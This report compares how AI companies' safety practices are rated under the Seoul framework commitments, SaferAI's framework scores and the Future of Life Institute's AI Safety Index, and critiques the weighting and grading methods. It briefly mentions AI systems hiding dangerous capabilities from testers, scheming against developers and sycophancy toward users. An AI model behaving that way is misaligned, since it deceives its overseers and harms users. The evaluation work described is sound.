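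The four companies that later joined the original sixteen were Magic, Nvidia, 01.AI and MiniMax. METR's list from March 2025 shows where all twenty stood:

- **Framework published (12):** Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI.
- **Related document only (2):** IBM, which summarised its existing governance practices, and Samsung, which published a framework for AI that runs on its devices.
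- **No framework (6):** 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI.

Ten of the original sixteen companies had published a framework. The count involves some judgement, because xAI's document was labelled a draft and a more lenient observer might accept Samsung's. It is also possible that a company on the March list had missed the February deadline.

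The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, applied a stricter test in its Seoul Commitment Tracker, which rates each signatory. On 19 February 2025, about a week after the deadline, it announced that most of the companies, including Mistral AI, Meta and xAI, had not fulfilled every part of the promise (The Midas Project, 2025). Mistral had published nothing, but Meta and xAI are both on METR's list of companies with frameworks. The two results are compatible because METR recorded whether a framework existed, while the Midas Project also considered what was in it. The Midas Project also credited many of the policies, including those of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, with addressing serious risks such as biological weapons and deceptive behaviour by models.

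The count had not risen by December 2025. Newer frameworks are harder to interpret, because a large developer may have published one to comply with California's law rather than to keep its promise.

### What each test can establish

The Seoul test shows clearly whether a company has published a safety framework. An internal framework does not count, because the promise was to publish one. But a company passes however weak its framework is, so SaferAI's scores for written safety frameworks are needed as well.

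The White House study covers far more of what companies do, including security and outside testing, but its individual scores are less certain. It is most useful for finding promises that nobody can verify, such as those on model weights, and for showing which document a company relies on for a point. Its overall ranking is less reliable because commitments with more indicators count for more. Public reporting, with seven indicators, counts more than three times as much as rewards for reporting flaws, with two. If all eight commitments counted equally, Microsoft would overtake Google for third place.

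A company can weaken a promise after passing either test, because each test covers only a single moment. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute found that the largest developers had weakened key safety commitments (Axios, *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, 2026). A count of published frameworks would not reveal this, because a company can weaken its commitments without taking its framework off its website.

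Legislators have used the Seoul promise more visibly than the White House scores. Stelling and colleagues identify the EU and California as the two jurisdictions that had built frameworks into their rules by late 2025. A duty to publish a framework is easy to write into law and to check, whereas a legislator who wanted companies to "advance privacy" would first have to decide what that meant.

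## SaferAI's scores for written safety frameworks

A company could pass the Seoul test with a weak framework, so researchers began to develop ways of grading the frameworks' content. Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung, working at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), proposed one of the first detailed schemes in *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024), when only four companies had published a framework. Stelling and colleagues, working at SaferAI, have since scored twelve frameworks on a scale from 0 to 100%. Anthropic came first with 34% and Cohere last with 8%.

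### The 2024 rubric

Alaga and colleagues propose seven criteria in three groups:

- **Effectiveness:** whether the framework would keep risks acceptable if the company followed it (credibility and robustness).
- **Adherence:** whether the company is likely to follow it (feasibility, compliance, and the empowerment of the staff who carry it out).
- **Assurance:** whether outsiders can check either of these things (transparency and external scrutiny).

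Twenty-one indicators make the criteria more concrete. One indicator for credibility is whether a clear chain of cause and effect links the framework's thresholds, tests and safeguards to an acceptable level of risk. Graders give the framework a letter for each criterion, from A ("gold standard") to F ("substandard"). The letter depends on how fully the framework satisfies the criterion, how much room for improvement remains, and whether the company's effort matches the stakes. A C means the effort falls just short of what the stakes require.

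Graders can apply the rubric in three ways. The first is a survey that outside researchers fill in. The second is a Delphi study, in which experts grade the frameworks, discuss their reasons at a workshop and can then revise their grades. The third is an audit, which suits the adherence criteria best because it is hard to tell from a published policy whether the people responsible for it have any real power.

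Alaga and colleagues acknowledge several weaknesses. They offer no sample commitments, so a company with a poor grade may not know what to write instead. They weight all seven criteria equally, although some probably matter more than others. Graders must also make many judgement calls and may struggle to distinguish adjacent grades. The only grades in the paper are illustrative ones for five unnamed frameworks.

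### How SaferAI scores a framework

SaferAI's 65 criteria come from a risk management framework that its founder, Siméon Campos, and colleagues published in 2025. It combines existing AI practices with methods from aviation, nuclear power and banking. The criteria fall into four dimensions, each worth a quarter of the total:

- **Risk identification:** how the company classifies known risks, looks for unknown ones and works out how they could cause harm.
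- **Risk analysis and evaluation:** how much risk the company will accept, and which measurements should trigger a response.
- **Risk treatment:** what safeguards the company will use, and how it will check that they keep working.
- **Risk governance:** who makes decisions, who can challenge them and who checks that staff follow the policy.

A framework can score 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100% on each criterion. It scores 0 for not mentioning the subject, 25% for a partial treatment with few details, 50% for a structured approach with important gaps, and 100% for meeting the highest possible standard. The steps are smaller at the ends of the scale because the scorers wanted to separate a brief mention from no mention.

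SaferAI scores firm wording, such as "we will", higher than discretionary wording, such as "we may consider", although its scorers apply no fixed deduction.

One researcher scored the first three dimensions and another scored governance. Two more then reviewed all 780 scores, which covered twelve companies on 65 criteria, for consistency. Stelling and colleagues suggest an improvement for each score, which gives companies the specific advice that the 2024 rubric lacked. But the reviewers checked existing scores instead of scoring independently, so there is no agreement rate to compare with the 89.4% in Stanford's 2025 index.

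### Scoring one criterion: risk tolerance

Risk tolerance is the maximum risk a company is willing to accept. To score well on SaferAI's first criterion for risk tolerance, a company must explicitly state its tolerance for each kind of risk in its framework. The company can describe a scenario instead of giving numbers.

Meta scored 75%, the highest mark. For each kind of risk, its framework lists "catastrophic outcomes we must strive to prevent", such as widespread economic damage from fraud and scams. xAI scored 50%. It set a misuse threshold of more than one hundred deaths or over $1 billion in damage from weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorism, but did not state how much risk of losing control of an AI system it would tolerate. Google DeepMind scored 10% because it referred to a "heightened risk of severe harm" without defining those terms.

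A second criterion calls for a risk tolerance that combines severity with probability. SaferAI's example is a less than 1% chance per year of economic damage above $500 million. No company scored more than 10%. OpenAI got 10% for defining severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but it gave no probability. Meta also got 10%, for hoping that its framework would encourage research on "the quantification of risks and benefits". This seems generous, since Meta set no limit for itself.

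Almost every company scored 0 for explaining how it set its risk tolerance. On all the risk tolerance criteria combined, Meta scored 22%, OpenAI 16% and xAI 13%.

xAI's threshold of a hundred deaths and OpenAI's of thousands define which events count as catastrophic, but neither company says how likely such an event would have to be before it considered a model too dangerous. Without that probability, an outsider cannot use the figures to check a decision to release a model, which helps explain the low totals.

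### From 65 criteria to one percentage

SaferAI combines the criteria in stages. In its July 2025 ratings, for which the Future of Life Institute (2025) reproduced some of the weights and scores, Anthropic scored 25, 0, 75 and 75% on four equally weighted criteria for decision-making, an average of 44%. Decision-making made up a quarter of the governance score, and governance a quarter of the total. Each criterion therefore counted for one sixty-fourth of the total, and raising one from 25 to 50% would have added only 0.4 percentage points to the total.

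The last step is a plain average of the four dimension scores. For Anthropic, Stelling and colleagues report 26, 21, 41 and 49%, which average 34.25%, rounded to 34%.

| Company | Identification | Analysis and evaluation | Treatment | Governance | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% | 33% |
| G42 | 17% | 18% | 24% | 38% | 24% |
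| Meta | 23% | 27% | 20% | 15% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 22% | 21% | 27% | 12% | 20% |
| Microsoft | 7% | 13% | 28% | 25% | 18% |
| Amazon | 11% | 16% | 23% | 21% | 18% |
| xAI | 22% | 21% | 5% | 16% | 16% |
| Nvidia | 14% | 11% | 14% | 23% | 16% |
| Magic | 12% | 14% | 8% | 10% | 11% |
| Naver | 7% | 7% | 8% | 18% | 10% |
| Cohere | 7% | 5% | 12% | 7% | 8% |
| Median | 16% | 17% | 21% | 20% | 18% |
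| Peer ceiling | 47% | 39% | 54% | 75% | 54% |

The weight given to governance affects the top rankings. If the total covered only the other three dimensions, OpenAI would lead Anthropic by 33% to 29%, and G42 would fall from third to fifth.

The percentages measure how fully a document covers a list of practices, so Anthropic's 34% doesn't mean that the company has dealt with a third of the danger from its models. The scores range from 8 to 34%, so even the best framework is far from SaferAI's ideal. The median of 18% indicates that a typical framework omits many subjects or mentions them only briefly.

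Nine of the twelve companies scored 0% on whether they commit to looking for risks outside familiar categories such as biological weapons and cyberattacks, and the other three scored at most 10%. OpenAI's first framework promised a "dedicated workstream" for finding new kinds of risk, but the version SaferAI scored did not include this promise. All twelve companies scored 0% on whether they promise not to interfere with what outside testers report.

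### What the peer ceiling means

The peer ceiling is the score a company would get if it matched the highest score any rated company received on each of the 65 criteria. SaferAI combines these scores using its usual weights and gets 54%, three times the median.

Stelling and colleagues use this figure to argue that better frameworks are feasible. If one company has already published a commitment, others will find it harder to call it impractical. The gap is widest in governance, where the ceiling is 75% and the median is 20%. Banks and companies in other industries have long used risk committees and internal auditors, so most AI companies could adopt them without waiting for new research. In risk analysis the ceiling is only 39%, and Stelling and colleagues suggest that good methods may not exist yet.

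The argument is more convincing about what companies could write than about what they could do. On 16 criteria, the top score belongs to a company other than Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI or Meta. The authors acknowledge that companies with less capable models may face less pressure to carry out their promises, which makes ambitious promises easier to publish. The calculation is also biased upward because taking the highest of twelve scores on each criterion tends to select scores that were too generous.

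### How current the scores are

SaferAI last updated its ratings in July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute. The scores above come from the paper, which was revised earlier that year, so a company's current rating may differ.

The scores also vary in how well they match the companies' current policies. In June 2026, OpenAI was still using its April 2025 framework, and xAI its August 2025 framework. Google DeepMind and Meta issued new versions in April 2026. Anthropic's score of 34% is for version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from May 2025. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) had reached version 3.4 by 8 July.

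Anthropic has a second document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, which it first published in December 2025. SaferAI left it out because the Responsible Scaling Policy was more comprehensive. But the framework defines large-scale harm with figures, including more than 50 deaths in one incident or $1 billion in damage, and xAI earned half marks on risk tolerance for a similar definition. Anthropic's score could therefore understate what it has committed to in writing.

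### Comparing scores over time

SaferAI published its first ratings in October 2024, using a different method. It gave six companies scores out of five, based on all their public documents, including research papers and system cards. Anthropic scored highest and xAI scored zero, as Chow reported in *Some Top AI Labs Have 'Very Weak' Risk Management, Study Finds*. SaferAI called a company's risk management strong only if it scored more than four, and *Towards Quantitative AI Risk Management*, SaferAI's account of the ratings, describes every company as far from that level.

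SaferAI has since scored only frameworks. Stelling and colleagues give three reasons. First, a framework is a formal commitment to continuing practice, while a system card or research paper may describe something a company did once. For example, a 2022 Anthropic paper described open-ended attempts to find unknown dangers in the company's models. SaferAI no longer gives credit for that work, because an outsider cannot tell whether Anthropic still does it. Second, large companies publish more than small ones, which could give them an advantage. Third, system cards vary so much in detail, even within one company, that scorers could not treat them consistently.

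This change makes comparisons with 2024 unreliable. MLex's *AI companies’ risk-management regimes are largely inadequate, reports find* (July 2025) described Meta's rise from 14% to 22% as an improvement. But Meta did not publish a framework until February 2025, so the first score was based on its other documents and the second on a single new policy. Publishing the policy was a real change in Meta's conduct, but the eight-point rise is a poor measure of it.

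Later comparisons are more reliable because SaferAI has kept its criteria fixed, but small differences may reflect the scorers' judgement. OpenAI's framework did not change between July 2025 and the paper's publication, but its governance score fell from 38% to 35%, and its risk identification score rose from 27% (Future of Life Institute, 2025) to 32%. The scorers reviewed companies' scores for consistency whenever another company changed its framework, which may explain the revisions. Since the score for an unchanged framework can move by five points in one dimension, Anthropic's overall lead of one point over OpenAI means little.

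### "May" and "will"

xAI and Google DeepMind both revised their frameworks while SaferAI was studying them. This let the researchers see how particular changes in wording affected the scores.

| Company and subject | Earlier version | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| xAI: outside testing | Commits to having outsiders test its safeguards | "May" give vetted outsiders unredacted versions of its publications |
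| xAI: law enforcement | Commits to notifying it "immediately" | "May notify" it |
| Google DeepMind: safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe enough) | "Will be updated" using new tests and threat models | "May be updated if deemed necessary" |
| Google DeepMind: AI that speeds up AI research | Gives doubling the 2020–2024 rate of progress as an example | "Substantially accelerating from historical rates" |
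| Google DeepMind: oversight | Names three internal councils | "Appropriate governance function" |

All these changes lowered the companies' scores on the relevant criteria. Stelling and colleagues accept that a company may have found its earlier promise badly designed, or may not have changed its internal practice. They object that neither company published a clear justification, so outsiders could not tell a sensible revision from a retreat. Anthropic, by contrast, explained at length why, in February 2026, it dropped its promise to pause development unilaterally.

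Companies also leave themselves discretion in less obvious ways. Some promise to develop safeguards later without specifying them. Others measure their risk against their competitors'. Meta's threshold applies only if a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, so a dangerous model might not reach it if another company's model could do the same damage. If several companies use such a test and one lowers its standards, the others have a reason to lower theirs.

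SaferAI's preference for firm wording invites an objection. GovAI's analysis of Anthropic's 2026 policy, *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, concludes that it is better for a company to be honest about constraints than to keep commitments it won't follow. Scoring that rewards the word "will" could encourage such commitments. A firm promise may also be less binding than it looks. An Anthropic employee's personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, points out that the company could always revise its policy and had warned that it might do so if competitors made no similar commitments.

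A specific promise is useful even if the company later withdraws it, because outsiders can see what it removed. Readers could identify the change in Google DeepMind's threshold for AI research only because the earlier version contained a number.

The scorers do not always seem to penalise hedging heavily. OpenAI and xAI both scored 50% on the criterion for halting development. OpenAI commits to "halt further development" at its most dangerous capability level, though the commitment does not cover withdrawing a model already in use. xAI writes only that it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" if the risks are "material and unjustifiable". xAI's promise is so much weaker that the equal scores are hard to justify.

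### Words, practice and quality

A framework score rates a written policy, and a company's conduct may be better or worse than its policy suggests. A company with careful internal procedures and a short policy could score below one with a detailed policy that its staff ignore. Stelling and colleagues cite xAI, which released its Grok 4 model without a system card despite promising to share test results.

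The authors reply that the criteria cover practices that companies ought to document publicly. Detailed promises may expose a company to legal claims, but the authors see that exposure as part of being accountable. A low score therefore means that the framework, taken at face value, probably describes inadequate risk management. This is a fair defence of marking down a vague document, but it doesn't show that a company with a higher score is safer. The authors say that outsiders cannot determine that without independent audits.

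The wording of the scale can obscure this limit. SaferAI's definition of a perfect score includes the phrase "implementation is exemplary". Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025) therefore told readers that 100% meant a company had implemented its measures in an exemplary way, although the scorers had read only what the company wrote about them.

SaferAI also acknowledges that it assesses whether a process is present, not how good it is. A company can earn points for defining a danger threshold even if the threshold is too high to be useful. Meta may be an example. It had SaferAI's best score for stating a risk tolerance in words, but the Future of Life Institute judged in December 2025 that Meta's trigger for adding safeguards was too high.

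SaferAI's scores often reflect how much detail a company gives. Amazon received the highest score for measures against model theft, 74%. Its framework spends nearly three pages on them and names specific encryption standards. xAI scored 0 for stating that it had "implemented appropriate information security standards". Amazon's account is far more useful to a security specialist, but neither score is based on a test of the company's defences. Stelling and colleagues reply that judging quality would require internal documents and data on how well the safeguards work, both of which could come from the audits that Alaga and colleagues proposed.

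### The aviation and nuclear benchmark

SaferAI chose its benchmark knowing AI companies would score badly. Stelling and colleagues call the benchmark aspirational and say low scores may be natural in such a young field. They use it anyway because regulators, investors and the public may expect the same assurance from AI developers as from other high-risk industries.

Scores can be much higher on an easier benchmark. *AI Safety Policies*, an earlier review by the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, gave Anthropic 82% and Amazon 58%, while SaferAI gave them 34% and 18%. The two groups read different documents, so the benchmark does not explain the whole gap. But a reader who saw only one of Anthropic's scores could easily conclude that the company was doing very well or very badly.

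The comparison with aviation is fairer for some criteria than for others. An AI company can appoint a risk officer or an internal auditor as easily as an airline can, yet the median score for having an executive risk officer was 0. Estimating the probability of a catastrophe is harder for AI developers because they are trying to prevent harms that have never happened, while traditional industries improved their safety practices by learning from accidents. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026), co-written by SaferAI staff, also finds that AI practice fits poorly with established risk management.

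Stelling and colleagues use the same difference to argue for high standards. Some AI harms could be irreversible or global, AI capabilities can improve unexpectedly, and an AI system might hide dangerous capabilities from its testers. Companies may therefore be unable to learn by trial and error. These risks are a good reason to demand more preparation, but they don't show that a particular practice from aviation would work for AI. Stelling and colleagues accept that effective methods may not exist yet.

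### SaferAI's role in G42's framework

SaferAI helped write the safety framework of G42, a technology company in the United Arab Emirates, and then ranked it third. The paper discloses this in footnotes. The same researchers reviewed the scores of G42 and the other companies.

A simpler explanation for G42's high rank is that advisers who know a set of criteria tend to recommend policies that satisfy them, though favouritism is also possible. G42 did best in governance, where it scored 90% both for having a dedicated risk committee of senior managers and for committing to annual external audits. No other company scored above 25% for a risk committee. Despite SaferAI's help, G42 was close to the median in both risk identification and risk analysis.

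G42's policy also contributes to the peer ceiling, so SaferAI helped write some of the industry practice it uses to show what is feasible. The effect on the total is probably small. With the July 2025 weights, replacing G42's score for its risk committee with the next-best score would lower the overall ceiling by about one point. Readers can check the quotations behind each of G42's scores, but they cannot know how an independent scorer would have treated the borderline cases.

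### Internal learning or public accountability

Stelling and colleagues conclude that the present frameworks are better suited to internal use than to public accountability. A company can use a framework internally to develop its methods and revise them as it learns. Regulators, customers and the public can use it to find out what the company will do and hold it responsible if it does something else.

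Discretionary wording makes a company's decisions hard for outsiders to predict, though it is reasonable in a working document because nobody yet knows which safeguards will prove effective. For example, OpenAI has a Safety Advisory Group that reviews evidence about dangerous capabilities, and SaferAI gave the company 90% for this committee. But OpenAI's leaders can make decisions without the group and accept any remaining risk themselves, so they can reject its advice without violating the framework.

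The authors do not say which purpose companies should choose. California has in effect chosen accountability, but the usefulness of its fines for violating a framework depends on the framework's wording. A company that wrote that it "may" update its safety case "if deemed necessary" would be much harder to fine than one that promised to update it after every failed test.

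## How the AI Safety Index turns evidence into letter grades

The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index draws on more evidence than SaferAI, which reads one document from each company. The index uses SaferAI's criteria for one of its six domains and covers test results, lawsuits, whistleblowing, lobbying and research in the others. Seven outside experts grade the companies on this evidence. In the Summer 2026 edition, published in July, Anthropic came first of nine companies with a C+, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The institute still listed that edition as current in early December 2026.

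### The evidence

The institute chose companies mainly from Arena, a public leaderboard of AI models, as it stood on 11 April 2026. It also wanted at least one company each from North America, Europe and Asia. DeepSeek had no model in the top ten, but the institute kept it for one more edition because DeepSeek was still investing heavily in advanced research.

Staff then compiled a file on each company, organised by indicator. The last column below shows what each indicator's share of the overall score would be if reviewers weighted all the indicators in a domain equally, though they can choose other weights.

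| Domain | Indicators | Main subjects | Share of total per indicator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 6 | Tests for dangerous capabilities, outside testing | 2.8% |
| Current harms | 9 | Safety benchmarks, privacy, incidents, military use | 1.9% |
| Safety frameworks | 4 | SaferAI's four dimensions | 4.2% |
| Existential safety | 4 | Plans and research for controlling future AI | 4.2% |
| Governance and accountability | 4 | Company structure, whistleblowing | 4.2% |
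| Information sharing | 10 | Published specifications, pledges, incident reports, lobbying | 1.7% |

Three of the four governance indicators concern whistleblowing. With equal weights, those three would make up an eighth of the total, more than four times the share of the indicator for whether a company tests its models for dangerous capabilities.

Most of the evidence comes from company documents, press reports and other researchers' benchmarks. The AI Whistleblower Initiative, a nonprofit that supports AI workers who want to report risks, helped with the research on whistleblowing policies. On 20 April the institute also emailed each company a 35-question survey, which Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai answered.

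The evidence cut-off was 3 June 2026, the day the reviewers received the files. The report's introduction mentions a model that OpenAI previewed on 26 June, too late to be included in the files. The gap between cut-off and publication mattered more in the previous edition. The Future of Life Institute stopped collecting evidence on 8 November 2025 and published on 2 December, so that edition missed new models from Google DeepMind, xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic.

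### From a file to a grade

The risk assessment domain shows how reviewers use the files. One of its indicators covers tests for dangerous capabilities, including whether a model could help someone make a biological or chemical weapon. According to the Future of Life Institute, the files contained the following:

- Anthropic had nine biology experts and two chemistry experts probe Claude Opus 4.7 for help with known weapons.
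- OpenAI compared GPT-5.5 with PhD-level scientists on laboratory problems and treated the model as "High" capability under its framework.
- Google DeepMind concluded that Gemini 3.1 Pro was below its threshold for this risk.
- Meta found that Muse Spark reached its "high risk" threshold before safeguards, and judged the remaining risk acceptable once it had added them.
- xAI published test results for Grok 4.1 but did not assign the model a risk level.
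- The files contained no test details for Z.ai and no mention of such tests by DeepSeek, Alibaba or Mistral.

Reviewers read this together with the evidence for the other five indicators, and each gave the company one letter grade for the whole domain. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind received a C+, Meta a D+, xAI a D- and the other four an F.

The written comments explain some of these grades. Two reviewers thought OpenAI had tested for the broadest range of risks. One praised Anthropic's tests of whether its model could do AI research by itself or scheme against its developers. Another found "gaping holes" in xAI's testing.

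The reviewers also thought that even the leading companies had left gaps. No company had run a human uplift trial on the model under review. Such a trial compares people with and without access to a model to see whether it makes a harmful task easier. Almost no company had obtained a fully independent review of its tests. Companies said little about the risks of using new models internally before release.

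Anthropic and OpenAI both had a B in this domain in December 2025 and have since dropped two steps. Because reviewers don't score individual indicators, outsiders cannot work out which evidence lowered the grades, though they could do so with SaferAI's scores.

### The Summer 2026 results

| Company | Overall | Score | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing |
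|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | F | C- | D- | F | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D- | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F | D- | F | F | F | D- |
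| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F | F | F | F | F | D- |

The institute describes OpenAI as the leader in risk assessment, although Anthropic and Google DeepMind received the same letter grade in that category. OpenAI's lead must therefore come from decimal scores that the results table does not show.

### Why 2.28 is a C

Each letter has a value on the scale that American universities use for grade averages. An A+ is worth 4.3, an A 4.0, an A- 3.7, and so on down to 0.7 for a D- and 0 for an F. The institute averages the reviewers' grades to get a score for each domain, then averages the six domain scores to get the overall score.

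The institute appears to round down, giving a company a letter grade only if its score reaches that grade's full value. OpenAI scored 2.28 and received a C (2.0), although its score was much closer to a C+ (2.3). Anthropic scored 2.66 and received a C+, although its score was closer to a B- (2.7). All 17 overall grades in the last two editions fit this rule.

The domain grades seem to follow the same rule. Averaging the letter values of OpenAI's six domain grades gives 2.10, which is 0.18 below its published score. The same calculation gives a figure below the published score for all nine companies, by 0.06 to 0.31 points. Rounding to the nearest letter would probably have made some averages too high and others too low.

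Rounding down can produce a grade that most reviewers didn't give. If four of five reviewers give a domain a C+ and the fifth gives it a C, the average is 2.24, so the table would show a C.

The Future of Life Institute's report is inconsistent about OpenAI's letter grade. One passage lists its score of 2.28 as a C+, but the results table and the institute's two-page summary list it as a C.

The table below compares the overall scores with those in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025). It also shows the letter grade each company would have received in 2026 if the institute had rounded to the nearest grade.

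| Company | December 2025 | July 2026 | Change | Letter in July 2026 | Nearest letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.67 | 2.66 | −0.01 | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | 2.31 | 2.28 | −0.03 | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | 2.08 | 2.01 | −0.07 | C | C |
| Meta | 1.10 | 1.32 | +0.22 | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | 1.12 | 0.88 | −0.24 | D- | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.98 | 0.87 | −0.11 | D- | D |
| xAI | 1.17 | 0.65 | −0.52 | F | D- |
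| DeepSeek | 1.02 | 0.47 | −0.55 | F | D- |
| Mistral | – | 0.33 | – | F | F |

Rounding to the nearest letter would raise six of the nine grades by one step and reduce the number of failing companies from three to one, Mistral. Neither method is wrong, but they would give readers quite different impressions of the same scores.

OpenAI fell from a C+ to a C when its score dropped by 0.03 points, while Google DeepMind lost more than twice as much and kept its C. OpenAI needed only about 0.12 more points in a single domain to return to its earlier score of 2.3. If five reviewers graded that domain, two of them could have made up the difference by each grading OpenAI one step higher.

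A change this small is not evidence that OpenAI's practices got worse. Its grades fell in three domains (risk assessment, governance and information sharing) and rose in two (current harms and existential safety). The test also changed. The institute added indicators for safety incidents and military use, and Robert Trager of Oxford University joined the panel. Changes like these are much harder to credit for the drops at xAI and DeepSeek, which each lost about half a point and got lower grades in four domains.

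### Four editions

The Future of Life Institute dates the first edition to November 2024. The index has since grown but has kept its six-domain structure.

- **November 2024:** Seven experts graded six companies.
- **July 2025:** OpenAI overtook Google DeepMind for second place. The Future of Life Institute credited OpenAI with being the only company to publish its whistleblowing policy, among other things. No company scored above a D for existential safety.
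- **December 2025:** The index covered eight companies and 35 indicators. Anthropic and OpenAI both received a C+.
- **July 2026:** Mistral joined, and the number of indicators rose to 37. Meta climbed from sixth to fourth place, while xAI dropped from fourth to seventh.

Max Tegmark, who chairs the institute, told Axios that companies had shown little or no interest in the survey at first, and that more than half now answered it. But the number of companies responding did not rise between the last two editions. *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025) reports that five companies also took part in December 2025, when the index covered only eight.

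### Seven reviewers and no fixed weights

The institute lets its expert reviewers weight each indicator by how important they think it is. This avoids a problem with Stanford's plain sum, where a trivial fact can count as much as an important one. But the institute acknowledges a tension between this freedom and keeping grades consistent.

The new indicator on military use covers every company, and by 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and Mistral had all sought defence work. But the Future of Life Institute reports that reviewers explicitly weighed this work only for Anthropic. They criticised its "questionable military engagements", including a reported link to a strike on a school in Iran. Anthropic still received the highest grade for current harms, so the criticism may have had little effect on its grade, but the reviewers may have overlooked similar work by its competitors.

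The safety frameworks domain has a similar problem. It is supposed to evaluate published frameworks, but Z.ai and Alibaba, which have none, received a D- instead of an F because reviewers gave them some credit for having dedicated safety teams. xAI, which has a framework, received a D, only one step higher.

Reviewers also disagreed about how to grade when they had little evidence. On governance at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, some found "not much to evaluate", while others pointed out that nobody had reported retaliation against whistleblowers there. All three companies received an F. The institute admits that it is hard to distinguish a company with poor practices from one that discloses little.

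The institute keeps reviewers' individual grades confidential, so outsiders cannot measure how often reviewers disagreed. An average of 2.0 could come from five reviewers who all agreed on a C, or from two As, a C and two Fs, in which case the grade would depend almost entirely on who is on the panel. By contrast, Stanford's team and the researchers who scored the White House pledges both published agreement rates.

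Confidentiality may let academics grade more frankly, because companies that fund research or hire their students cannot see who gave which mark. But the institute could publish the range of grades in each domain without naming anyone.

### Marks for answering the survey

One of the ten indicators for information sharing is whether a company completed the institute's own survey. The institute runs the survey to fill gaps in what companies publish, for example on whistleblower protections and the independence of outside testers. Answering it makes a company more transparent, because the institute publishes the responses in full. But the indicator also rewards companies for cooperating with the organisation that grades them.

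If reviewers weighted all ten indicators equally, getting an A instead of an F on this one would raise the overall score by about 0.07 points. xAI did not answer in 2026, for the first time since the index began, and missed a D- by 0.05 points. Not answering could therefore have lowered its grade from a D- to an F, although it would explain only a small part of xAI's half-point fall.

Answering can also expose a company to specific criticism that companies silent on the subject avoid. OpenAI disclosed that its staff were widely using a model before outsiders had finished testing it. The institute notes that no other company explained how its outside testing related to internal use, yet it made the delay one of its main criticisms of OpenAI.

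The survey also lets companies describe themselves favourably. Meta and Anthropic reported that they had "substantially implemented" their frameworks, while the files list OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's as in progress. The institute cannot verify these descriptions, so the difference may come from how strictly each company judged itself.

### Marks for endorsing a ban on superintelligence

Another indicator in the same domain is whether a company has endorsed the Superintelligence Statement of October 2025. Superintelligence means AI that would outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks. The statement calls for a ban on developing it until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely.

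The Future of Life Institute organised this statement, according to Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). The institute's own announcement, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), also describes the statement as the institute's initiative. The index's definition of the indicator mentions the broad coalition behind the statement but not the institute's role. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who sits on the grading panel, signed the statement.

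The indicator measures agreement with one of the institute's policies more than safety practice, because a company could have excellent safeguards and still oppose a ban. The institute argues that endorsing the statement publicly commits a company to restraint where the dangers are greatest, which is a reason to care about the statement.

Z.ai is the only company whose chief executive signed the statement. A few employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind also signed, but none of those companies' leaders did. The indicator probably had little effect on the top of the ranking, since none of the leading companies could gain much from it. It may have mattered lower down, where Z.ai finished 0.01 points ahead of Alibaba, which neither answered the survey nor endorsed the statement.

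### Existential safety

Existential safety covers how companies plan to control future AI systems that could match or exceed human abilities. It counts for a sixth of the total. The institute gives it a separate domain because major governance frameworks don't explicitly address it and prominent researchers consider planning for such risks urgent.

The four indicators cover a company's strategy, its internal monitoring of models, its own safety research and its support for outside researchers. Reviewers thought even the leading companies had no explicit strategy. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind scored higher than the others only because of their research and their support for outside researchers. According to the report's text, no company exceeds a C- here, but the highest grade in the table is a D+.

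Some reviewers also rejected the companies' main technical approaches. One argued that interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, is inadequate as a main strategy because detecting a problem does not prevent it. Another objected to relying on alignment, or training a model to behave as intended, arguing that harms such as suicides involving chatbots can happen when a model is too eager to please its user. These are serious positions, but the scientific debate is unsettled, and a different panel might well have given more credit for the same research.

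Removing the existential risk domain would raise Anthropic's score to about 2.9, a B-, and OpenAI's to about 2.4, a C+. Google DeepMind would keep its C and Meta its D+, and the order of the top four would stay the same. Someone who thinks existential risk is too speculative to grade can therefore still accept that ranking, but not the letter grades for Anthropic and OpenAI.

### An advocate with a like-minded panel

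Axios raised the broader objection that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk and that several of its panel members share its concerns. The institute's advocacy includes the Superintelligence Statement and a multimillion-dollar campaign for AI regulation, launched in February 2026.

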